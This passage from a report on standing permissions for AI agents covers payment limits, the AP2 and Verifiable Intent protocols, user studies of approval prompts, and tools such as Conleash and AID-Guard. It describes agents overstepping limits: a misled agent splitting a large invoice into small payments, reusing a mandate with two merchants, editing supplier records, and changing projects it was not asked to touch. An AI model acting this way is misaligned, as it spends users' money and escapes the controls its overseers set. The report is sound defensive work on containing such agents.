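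The benefit can be large. Suppose Maria's firm makes 200 payments of 50 euros and 10 payments of 10,000 euros each month, and one in 1,000 of each kind is wrong. Suppose also that she catches 5% of the wrong ones if she has to review all 210, but 17% if she reviews only the ten large ones. These are the late and early rates from Anthropic's test:

| Arrangement | Expected loss avoided per month | Prompts |
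|---|---|---|
| Maria reviews all 210 payments | 5.50 euros | 210 |
| Small payments run under a standing permission | 17 euros | 10 |

The standing permission roughly triples the protection and eliminates 200 prompts. The firm loses only 50 cents' worth of protection on the small payments. The gain would be smaller if fatigue explained only part of the difference between the two rates.

It also assumes that the permission really is restricted to payments of 50 euros. If Maria has clicked "always allow" for the payment tool, the agent can make a 10,000-euro payment without asking, and the firm loses the protection for large payments, where it matters most. The developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* had similar trouble with broad access. One asked an agent to change only one project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too, which its permission allowed.

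### Yan's study of rules that people wrote themselves

People who set their own rules in advance might avoid both the prompts and the unwanted actions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

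One group of 34 people approved or refused every action, and a model screened the actions for another group of 44. The remaining 35 first set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

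The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), which amounts to about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

This looks like strong evidence against standing permissions until one traces how the unwanted actions got through:

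| Rule | Times chosen | Overreach actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15, automatically | 0 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133, after the person approved | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

People rarely used the rules to give permission in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran because the person had just seen a description of the action and approved it, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Blocking those 15 would have raised the share of overreach this group stopped to about 46%, still well below the 60% for people who reviewed everything.

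The weaker protection therefore came mostly from how people answered the prompts. People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% for those who reviewed every action. The approval rate was higher with standing rules for all seven actions, including the lounge pass (61% against 32%).

The two rates aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, and they may have been the most cautious. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if people would have refused every action that their "allow" and "never" rules handled, the group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

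Yan's data can't show why they approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, so they looked less carefully at later requests. They didn't notice any loss of control, and rated their control over the assistant about as highly as the other groups did.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, because a user can welcome an action that goes beyond the task. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of the people who reviewed everything also approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulation, Yan asked people about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

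The study weakens the simplest argument against standing permissions, which is that they are dangerous because they remove a human decision. That decision protects people only if they sometimes refuse, so replacing "always allow" with "ask" may not help much, since people may keep approving the same actions one at a time.

But the results don't show that "allow" rules are safe. People set only ten, too few to have much effect on the total, but those ten let through every overreach action they covered. By contrast, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had saved such a rule. The simulation also lasted only one day, with fixed actions and no attacker, so it couldn't test what happens when a permission stays in place for a year while the agent gets new tools, which is when the case against standing permissions is strongest.

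The rules didn't clearly save time either. They reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who used them spent 129 seconds on average, including setup, compared with 142 for those who reviewed everything. That difference could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, because people set the rules only once.

Only the "never" rules stopped all the overreach they covered, and they did it without needing anyone's attention. They also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked no required actions, because both of the actions in that category were overreach. Only ten of the 35 people chose it. When they set the rule, they didn't know what the assistant would try to read.

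## Setting limits on authority granted in advance

In Yan's study, people could let the assistant spend money, make it ask first or forbid it, but they couldn't cap its spending at 50 dollars. A bounded permission is a standing permission with limits of this kind, which software enforces. With one, Maria could stop approving small invoices without giving the agent free use of the payment tool.

### Seven limits on small invoices

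Suppose Maria's firm buys paper, coffee and cleaning supplies from three regular suppliers, whose invoices rarely exceed 500 euros. She gives the invoice agent permission to pay them, with these limits:

| Limit | Maria's setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice agent, identified by its own key | Another program using the permission |
| Payees | Three suppliers, each with one account number | Payments to a stranger or a changed account |
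| Amount | At most 500 euros per payment | Large payments without review |
| Number of uses | 10 payments a month | A flood of small payments |
| Total | 2,000 euros a month | Small payments adding up to a large loss |
| Expiry | 31 December | A forgotten permission staying in force |
| Revocation | Maria or Elena can cancel it at any time | Further payments after someone notices a problem |

The payment software checks every limit just before each payment. If the agent has already made n payments this month, worth s euros in all, a new payment of a euros must satisfy:

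a ≤ 500, n + 1 ≤ 10 and s + a ≤ 2,000

A payment that fails one of these three checks goes to Maria, who can still approve it individually.

The 4,800-euro invoice is far over the 500-euro limit for a single payment, so Maria would see it. But a misled agent could split it into ten payments of 480 euros, each small enough to go through. With limits only on the amount and number of payments, the agent could spend up to 10 × 500 = 5,000 euros a month without asking. The limit on total spending allows only four of the 480-euro payments, which come to 1,920 euros. The fifth would bring the total to 2,400 euros, so the software holds it for Maria.

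The limit on payees should identify them by account number, because a fraudulent invoice can carry a real supplier's name. The agent also must not be able to edit the supplier records, or it could change an account number there and then pay the new account.

### Which payments count towards a total

A spending limit can allow much more than its owner expects. Documentation from Dakota, a payments company, distinguishes a budget that all payees share from a budget for each payee. With three payees, an agent can spend 10,000 a month if they share a budget of that size, but 30,000 if each has its own. With separate budgets, adding a fourth payee raises the total to 40,000 without anyone changing an amount.

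The total also needs a rule for when it resets. Dakota resets it at the start of each calendar period. A rolling 30-day window would wrongly block some payments due on the 15th of every month, because 15 February and 15 March are only 28 days apart. With calendar months, however, Maria's agent could spend 2,000 euros on 31 October and another 2,000 the next morning. If the firm can't accept that, it could add a daily limit.

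Changing a spending limit can accidentally reset the total the agent has already spent. In an earlier version of Dakota's system, a customer who wanted a different limit had to cancel the permission and create a new one, which Dakota says "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Now the customer can amend the permission and keep the total. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

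### AP2 with the user present

Maria's payment software can enforce her limits because all of the firm's payments go through it. Limits are harder to enforce in online shopping, because the agent, the merchant and the payment company may belong to different organisations, and each organisation needs evidence of what the user allowed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to provide this evidence in a common format.

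AP2 puts the user's authorisation into two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the payment details) and sometimes to the card network.

When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
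2. A "trusted surface" shows the user the purchase and the payment. This is a screen run by ordinary code, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't allow a language model to control it.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a digest of the merchant's checkout, so neither works for a different cart.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
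5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart and takes the payment.

This binds an approval to one exact action across several companies. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this binding, since the user sees the finished purchase anyway.

### AP2 with the user absent

The protocol adds steps when the user leaves before the agent has found anything to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent has to repeat back its understanding of what to buy. If the user agrees, the trusted surface signs "open" mandates, which contain limits on the purchase instead of its final details.

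The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its matching private key and sends both sets. A thief who copied only the open mandates couldn't use them without the private key. But an agent that has been misled can still sign, so only the limits protect the user in that case.

In the sample purchase in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant, and the open mandate expires after an hour. The agent buys a pair of shoes for $199. The merchant checks the items and the credential provider checks the payment, and both must use ordinary code to do so.

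Most of Maria's seven limits have an equivalent in AP2. A user can set a range for the amount, a list of payees, a maximum number of payments, a total budget and the dates on which the agent may pay. The exception is revocation, because the core specification doesn't describe how a user would cancel an open mandate early. It does recommend the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. The budget example is 1000.00, with no unit specified. Two companies could therefore interpret the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100.

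AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lets the user list acceptable alternatives for an item. In its example, the cart must contain one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes but no socks.

It is harder to stop an agent from using a mandate twice. An agent could send the same open mandate to two merchants and buy a pair of shoes from each, and each merchant would receive a valid order for one pair. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one. But this rule relies on the agent's side to comply, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The credential provider could catch the second payment if it handles both, but if the payments go through different providers, neither has a record of both.

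PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shared service proposed by EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body. The service could record a mandate's current status for all the companies involved, including when purchases recur or count towards a spending limit. That would give the companies a common record, but it would also put a lot of information about people's shopping in one place. AP2 currently shares with each company only the constraints that company needs to check.

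A merchant or credential provider can stop a purchase if it can't tell whether the purchase fits the user's standing permission. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes an error message that brings the user back to approve the finalized purchase, which then goes through an ordinary approval gate instead of relying on the standing permission.

### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a similar design, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, says merchants could use the record to decide whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation.

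Its two modes closely match AP2's. In immediate mode, the user signs the final checkout and payment. In autonomous mode, the user signs constraints tied to the agent's key. The project's description on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, gives a lifetime of about 15 minutes for immediate mode and 24 hours to 30 days for autonomous mode.

AP2 sets no such range, and its one-hour sample would be too short for many tasks people want an agent to do in their absence. A price may take weeks to drop. But a 30-day mandate gives an attacker 30 days to exploit it, and the user may have bought the shoes elsewhere on the third day and forgotten about the agent.

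A permission's lifetime, whether short or long, does not account for what else has changed by the time the agent pays. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in a draft proposal for an internet standard, argue that an agent also needs reliable information about outside conditions at that moment, such as the state of the market or of the wallet it pays from. They describe two families of constraints in Verifiable Intent, one on what the agent may purchase, such as permitted merchants and items, and one on how it may pay, such as permitted payees. The draft would add a third for outside conditions. This resembles the check of current facts in commit-time authorization, with the conditions written into the permission.

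Google and Mastercard have contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. The two overlap somewhat, because AP2's signed mandates are also meant to serve as evidence in disputes.

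Public progress since then has been modest. In August 2026, AP2's documentation still said that two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, would continue developing the specification. A company that builds on either design now should therefore expect the details to change.

### Access for a single task

Maria's permission lasts until December, although the agent needs it for only a few minutes a day. Her firm could instead issue access when a task starts and withdraw it when the task ends. The blog post *the day one permissions nobody revoked on day ninety* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that an agent hold no credentials of its own between tasks. The agent would request one when it needs to act. That credential would cover only that task and tool, and would not exceed the permissions of the person who started the task.

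At nine each morning, the payment software could issue the invoice agent a credential that works for the day's matched invoices and expires when the agent has paid the last one. By the time a malicious email arrived at two in the afternoon, the agent would be unable to pay anyone without new access. The firm could require Maria's approval for any access request outside the usual schedule.

The blog cites data that organisations with excessive permissions for AI systems have about four and a half times as many security incidents as those without. The permissions may not be the cause, because an organisation that is careless about permissions is probably careless about other things too. The blog also recommends writing down why each permission exists. Otherwise, whoever takes over the system can't tell which permissions are still necessary and renews them all.

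Someone has to work out what access a task requires, and requesting too little will interrupt the work. *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, lets a user describe the access in ordinary language, such as permission to see a calendar for July. A language model turns this description into a formal permission, which the user can review and change. If the permission is too narrow, the system blocks the agent and shows the user what is missing, so the user can add it without granting full access.

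Withdrawing access is harder if permissions overlap. Suppose Maria lets the agent read October's invoices, and a colleague later lets it read all of this year's. If Maria withdraws her permission at the end of October, the agent can still read the October invoices under her colleague's. AC4A leaves users to manage such overlaps. A safer design would show Maria what the agent can still access after she clicks "remove".

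### Turning a plan into limits

A plan can help determine what access a task needs. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user approves or changes the list before the work starts. People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests, but an approved plan does not restrict the agent if it exists only as text for the agent to read. AC4A can infer the permissions a plan requires and process them in the same way as a written request, so the software can enforce them.

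Suppose the invoice agent proposes to read this month's invoices, match them with orders and pay the ones that match. The software could turn the first two steps into read access to one mailbox folder and the order system. It can't yet set proper limits for the third step, because the agent hasn't read the invoices. Splitting the plan in two is therefore better. Maria first approves the reading and matching, and the agent returns a list of payees and amounts. Her second approval covers only those payments.

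The agent may also change its plan and decide to search the whole mailbox for a missing invoice. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The agent can revise its steps within the folder, but has to ask Maria before it searches elsewhere.

### Reusing an approval within set arguments

Many permissions start with a single approval rather than a plan. The usual choice is between "allow once" and "always allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes choices in between. Its program, Conleash, sits between an agent and its tools and inspects the values (arguments) the agent passes in each call.

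In one example, an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices. Conleash lets the user allow searches in the current file only or in the whole folder. If the user chooses the folder, later searches there run without a prompt. When the agent tries to search the user's entire home directory, Conleash prompts the user again, even though the tool is the same.

Conleash describes every call by four things: where the data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call runs automatically only if it falls within an approved boundary on all four:

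call ⊑ boundary when source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊆ sensitivity′ and effects ⊆ effects′

The marks on the right show the approved values. Both ⊑ and ⊆ mean "falls within". If the user approved only reading the sales folder, a call to read one file in it falls within that permission, but a call to delete the file does not.

Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". Conleash tracks sensitive data between calls to enforce these prohibitions. If the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, Conleash treats the archive as sensitive and blocks the email.

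Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had approved. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). Nobody would have seen the 13 it missed. Conleash compares boundaries using ordinary logic, but a language model first has to translate each call into the four categories, and a wrong translation can make a dangerous call look permitted. The researchers assumed that the tools weren't malicious.

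In a study of 16 people, participants chose Conleash's limited "always allow" three and a half times as often as people chose the unlimited version in the ordinary design, and 15 preferred Conleash. This shows that people will use narrower options if the screen offers them, but not that they chose the right ones. More standing permissions are an improvement only if the limits are tight enough.

None of Conleash's four categories includes an amount of money, so it would not distinguish a payment of 480 euros from one of 48,000 to the same supplier. At Maria's firm, it would work better for controlling the agent's access to files and email, with separate limits for payments.

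### When a rule doesn't fit the next case

Conleash can also generalise from several decisions. If a user allows the agent to read two files in a project, Conleash can merge those approvals into permission to read the whole folder. The user sees fewer prompts, but may have had a reason to allow those two files that doesn't apply to the rest of the folder.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test system to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. They tried six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case didn't necessarily fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues found that no design worked best everywhere, although input from users could greatly improve privacy and security.

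Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often real people would accept a bad rule. For example, suppose Maria approves 480 euros for coffee in November, and the software suggests a rule to pay any invoice from this supplier up to 500 euros. If November's order was unusually large because of a staff party, a 480-euro invoice in January would be a sign that something is wrong, but the software would still pay it under the rule.

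One remedy is to show her what the rule would have done in the past. If the screen lists the last 12 invoices from this supplier, mostly for around 90 euros, she can see that a 500-euro limit is too high. The software could also let new rules expire after a month unless she renews them.

### Payments whose outcome is unknown

The limits on the number and total amount of payments depend on an accurate count, but a lost connection can leave the software without a record of whether a payment went through. If the software counts the payment as failed, it restores part of the budget that the agent may already have spent.

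*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that keeps the count correct in these cases. The software reserves one use of the permission before it sends the request. If the reply gets lost, that use stays reserved and the agent can't get a replacement. The software releases the use only after the outside service has confirmed that nothing happened and has blocked the original request from arriving late. Each use can therefore produce at most one effect, provided the service supports these checks. If it doesn't, the use stays reserved and the software doesn't retry automatically.

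*LEANGUARD* (2026), another system for controlling tool calls, similarly records a reservation before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while the outcome is unknown.

AID-Guard's published design counts uses and not money, but Maria's firm could apply the same idea to her total. If r is the value of payments with an unknown outcome, the check becomes:

s + r + a ≤ 2,000

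Suppose the agent has spent 1,400 euros, a payment of 450 is unresolved, and it now wants to pay 300. Together these come to 2,150 euros, which exceeds the authorized total, so the new payment has to wait. If the software ignored the unresolved payment, it would calculate 1,700 and approve the new one, which could take spending over the total. The software also has to check the sum and reserve the amount in one step, or two payments made at the same moment could both use the last 300 euros.

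The design also specifies that revocation cannot stop a payment once the software has committed the request for sending.

Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard partly on the test version of Stripe, a payment service. All 210 trials of the main design ended as they had predicted, and in 30 further trials, overlapping attempts to confirm and cancel a payment caused no duplicates. When the researchers gave an attacker complete control of the agent's requests, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. These results depend on every route to the outside service going through AID-Guard, which doesn't look for routes the installer forgot to list.

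When users had to approve the exact actions in advance, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 35 to 44 percentage points. In a separate comparison, the agent completed nine or ten more harmless tasks under a looser setting than under the strictest one, with no unsafe effects observed in 864 test runs. This suggests that allowing some variation can be worthwhile, although the right amount will depend on how much harm an unwanted action would do.

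### Widening authority in stages

A firm that doesn't yet know how reliable its agent is can start with tight control and relax it later. Imagine, for example, a clinic that lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It could supervise the system in three stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
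| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Only the first stage is an approval gate. In the later stages, the AI has a standing permission, and a physician checks for mistakes afterward. Reviewing decisions afterward could be acceptable if the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, because a wrong decision would do limited harm. The same stages would be much riskier for a drug with dangerous side effects.

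A clean record over 100 reviewed cases also provides limited reassurance. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100. The chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 patients, that chance falls below 1%, so the second stage provides much stronger evidence. But if the physician notices only 60% of the mistakes, the chance that all 500 cases look clean is about 5%. And if the mistake rate is one in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer would more likely than not find no mistakes in 500 cases.

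Maria's firm could use similar stages for small invoices. She would approve the first 100 payments, check the next 400 the day after the agent makes them, and then check 20 each week. The later checks can't recover money already paid, but they can lead her to cancel the permission. The monthly total limits how much the agent can lose before she does.

The firm should also decide in advance when to return to the first stage, such as after a serious mistake or when the agent gets a new model or a new source of data. 500 good payments by the old agent are weak evidence about an agent that works differently.

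### Purchases that meet every limit

Software can check that a purchase satisfies the user's limits, but the user may still not want it. AP2's other shopping example is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The protocol has fields for the merchant, items, quantity and price, but no standard field for "close to the main stage", so two last-row seats for $990 could pass every check. Developers can define new kinds of constraint, and a merchant with a seat map could ask the user to confirm, but many wishes are hard to express as rules that a merchant's software can test.

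Constraints let a verifier confirm only that a purchase matches the part of the user's intent that someone wrote down. AP2's specification overstates this when it says that they let a verifier confirm that a purchase matches the user's intent.

The same thing can happen with Maria's invoices if one of her three suppliers bills 480 euros for coffee that never arrived. The right agent is paying the correct account, the amount is under 500 euros, and the payment fits within the total limit. Matching the invoice with an order wouldn't help if a colleague had cancelled the order by phone and nobody had updated the records. An attacker who broke into the supplier's billing system could keep sending invoices for 480 euros, and the agent would pay four a month.

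Tighter limits reduce the loss in such cases but don't reveal that anything is wrong. Maria could ask the warehouse to confirm deliveries, so the software could check each invoice against a separate source. For a shopper, the right to return a purchase may be more useful than another constraint. The shoes in AP2's sample come with 30-day returns, but concert tickets often can't be returned.
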